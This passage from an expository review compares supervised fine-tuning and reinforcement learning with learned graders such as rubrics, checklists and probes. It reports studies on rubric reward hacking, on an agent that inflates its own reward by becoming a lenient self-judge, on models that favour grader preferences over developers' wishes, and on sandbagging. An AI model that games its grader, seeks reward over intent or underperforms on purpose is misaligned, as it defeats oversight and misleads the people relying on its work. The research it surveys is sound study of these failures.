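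They didn't train an agent on plans written by the expert, so their results can't show whether an expert's time is better spent criticising the agent's plans or writing good ones for it to imitate.

### Rubrics written from expert answers

An expert can also put their judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics for questions in medicine and science. A language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. A second model, the judge, then checks each new answer against them. In the simplest version, the reward is

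r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With their weights for different kinds of criteria, a rubric for the running example might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the data and the wording changed together | Essential | 1.0 |
| Stays within the budget for one experiment | Essential | 1.0 |
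| Avoids reporting results that the agent never looked up | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Explains what each possible result would mean | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions variation between random seeds | Optional | 0.3 |

A well-written proposal to retrain on half of the new data could miss the first criterion and meet the rest. Its reward would be 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, which is high for a proposal that overlooks the central point. Someone also has to solve most of the problem before writing the first criterion, but the same rubric can then be used to grade thousands of attempts at the task.

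Gunjal and colleagues compared several kinds of training for a 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In the rubric rows below, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up the rubric's weights.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge sees only the question and answer | 23.9% |
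| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| RL, rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers seem to have been more useful here for writing rubrics than for imitation. But HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and the same small model judged both the training and test answers. RL therefore trained the model on the kind of scoring the test used, so the 15.5-point gap probably overstates RL's advantage in medical quality.

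Rubrics can also leave out faults that nobody expected. In a separate test, removing all pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter.

RL can exploit a rubric's omissions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the RL-trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but equally strong judges preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. The trained model had learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of unlisted qualities such as precision, relevance and brevity. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not remove it, because even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly does not score the qualities it omits.

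*Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes any single criterion harder to exploit but can't supply a missing one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubrics before RL begins, which deals more directly with omissions.

### Checklists and lenient judges

Dividing a judgement into parts can make it more reliable, even if the list of parts is imperfect. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned requests into checklists of yes-or-no questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. The requests had requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, but they used the program only to measure the results.

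If a judge's errors on K checklist items are independent, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items, while the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can reach 0.25. But averaging gives an answer partial credit even when failing one requirement makes it useless. Dash and colleagues give a condition under which a checklist still provides a more accurate training signal than one overall verdict. For a five-item checklist and the measured error rates of their smaller judge, the condition holds for failed answers that meet up to two items, but not for those that meet three or four. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover near misses, which are often the hardest cases in research.

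Checklists helped more than overall verdicts when the judge was weak. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the agent's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with checklists and to 80.8% with overall verdicts. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the agent scored slightly higher with overall verdicts (85.6%) than with checklists (85.0%).

The worst results came when the agent judged its own work and training updated the same weights for both roles. The agent could then raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. After 400 steps its reward had risen, but its IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues prevented this with labelled examples of correct judging and a penalty for saying "yes" too readily. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain that depended on labels from outside the model.

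### Learning what the grader wants

An agent can over-optimise without knowing anything about its grader, but it could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking. They took versions of the model from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader, the experiment doesn't show how often a model forms such beliefs by itself.

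This could make Ye and Benton's loop less effective. Updating the proxy removes the reward for an old trick, but an agent that tries to please its grader might adapt to the new preferences just as quickly. A team could check for this in the running example by telling the agent that the reviewers like ambitious proposals. The files would be the same, so an agent with good judgement should still propose testing the old model.

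### SFT compared with RL on a learned grader

Dash and colleagues also compared their method with SFT on answers from the 120-billion-parameter model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison while training Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims.

Prasad and colleagues used probes as graders. These are small networks that take a language model's internal activity as input. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web searches to label claims as supported or unsupported, and the probes learned to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, the agent could keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. Using the probes for the first 300 steps of RL cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000 in web searches alone.

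| Study | Measure | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Same | Mathematics (MATH500) | 87.6% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| Same | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 35.7% | 31.8% | 39.3% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Fewer false claims, corrections added to the text | about 31% | 39.4% | 58% |
| Same | Fewer false claims, corrections kept separate | not given | 9.6% | 31% |

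RL did better in every row, but both SFT baselines have weaknesses. Dash and colleagues tried several learning rates for RL and reported the best, but they do not describe doing the same for SFT. They also do not mention filtering the larger model's answers, although a program could have removed the incorrect ones. The SFT model also learned only from another model's answers. Hou and colleagues had found that demonstrations close to a model's own behaviour preserve its other abilities better, so different data might have prevented some of the loss in mathematics.

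Prasad and colleagues used better data. Judging by the number of training steps, they fine-tuned on the roughly 176,500 of the starting model's withdrawals and corrections that Gemini had accepted, which amounts to rejection sampling. But they tried only two learning rates, one of which often produced gibberish, and evaluated the other with a single seed. With corrections added to the text, SFT improved on the starting model by about 8 points and RL by about 27. Better settings might have narrowed that gap, but it is so large that they probably wouldn't have closed it.

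The probes sometimes flagged true claims, and the RL-trained model kept almost none of these, whereas before training it had kept between 29% and 44%. Keeping a claim had never earned a positive reward during training, so the model learned to back down whenever a probe flagged one. Such errors were rare enough that the overall result was still good, but an agent choosing experiments would need to do better, because it should sometimes defend a sound proposal against a mistaken objection.

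The quality of the grader mattered more than the use of RL. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma on its own written verdicts instead of the probes' scores, and it made more false claims than before. Dash and colleagues gained nothing from using a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge. Both studies dealt with questions of fact or explicit rules, so they show only that RL can beat SFT when a learned grader tracks a fairly clear standard, which is easier than tracking research judgement.

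### Demonstrated reasoning when rewards are weak

Good demonstrations may matter even more to a team with an unreliable grader. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied RL under three conditions: only eight training problems, an answer key that was wrong for 70% of the problems, and a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

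Some models did well when trained on only eight mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to come close to its highest training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The Llama model's attempts were more varied, but its written reasoning supported its correct answers less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising answers, so the variety GRPO needs isn't enough if the reasoning is poor.

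They then tried to prepare the base version of the Llama model for RL by fine-tuning it on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full worked reasoning or final solutions only. Before fine-tuning, they also trained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | 70% wrong answer keys | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on final solutions | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
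| Mathematical text, then SFT on final solutions | No clear gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| SFT on worked reasoning | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then SFT on worked reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Worked reasoning was the deciding factor under all three conditions. Extra mathematical text increased its effect but couldn't replace it. After SFT on worked reasoning, the model's reasoning also supported its answers more often, and its training reward rose for longer before levelling off. These results suggest that, before starting RL, a team with a weak grader should record how its researchers reached their decisions.

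*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also broadly found that SFT and RL were reliable together under weak supervisors, but neither was reliable alone.

Rahman and colleagues tested this preparation on one small model and only in mathematics. They also used reliable answer keys to select the demonstrations, keeping only worked reasoning that led to the correct answer. A research team working on tasks that experts must judge would have to choose its demonstrations without such keys.

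The wrong answer keys were a fairly demanding test because each contained the model's most common mistake on that problem. But the mistakes varied from problem to problem, unlike those of an expert who always overrates ambitious experiments.
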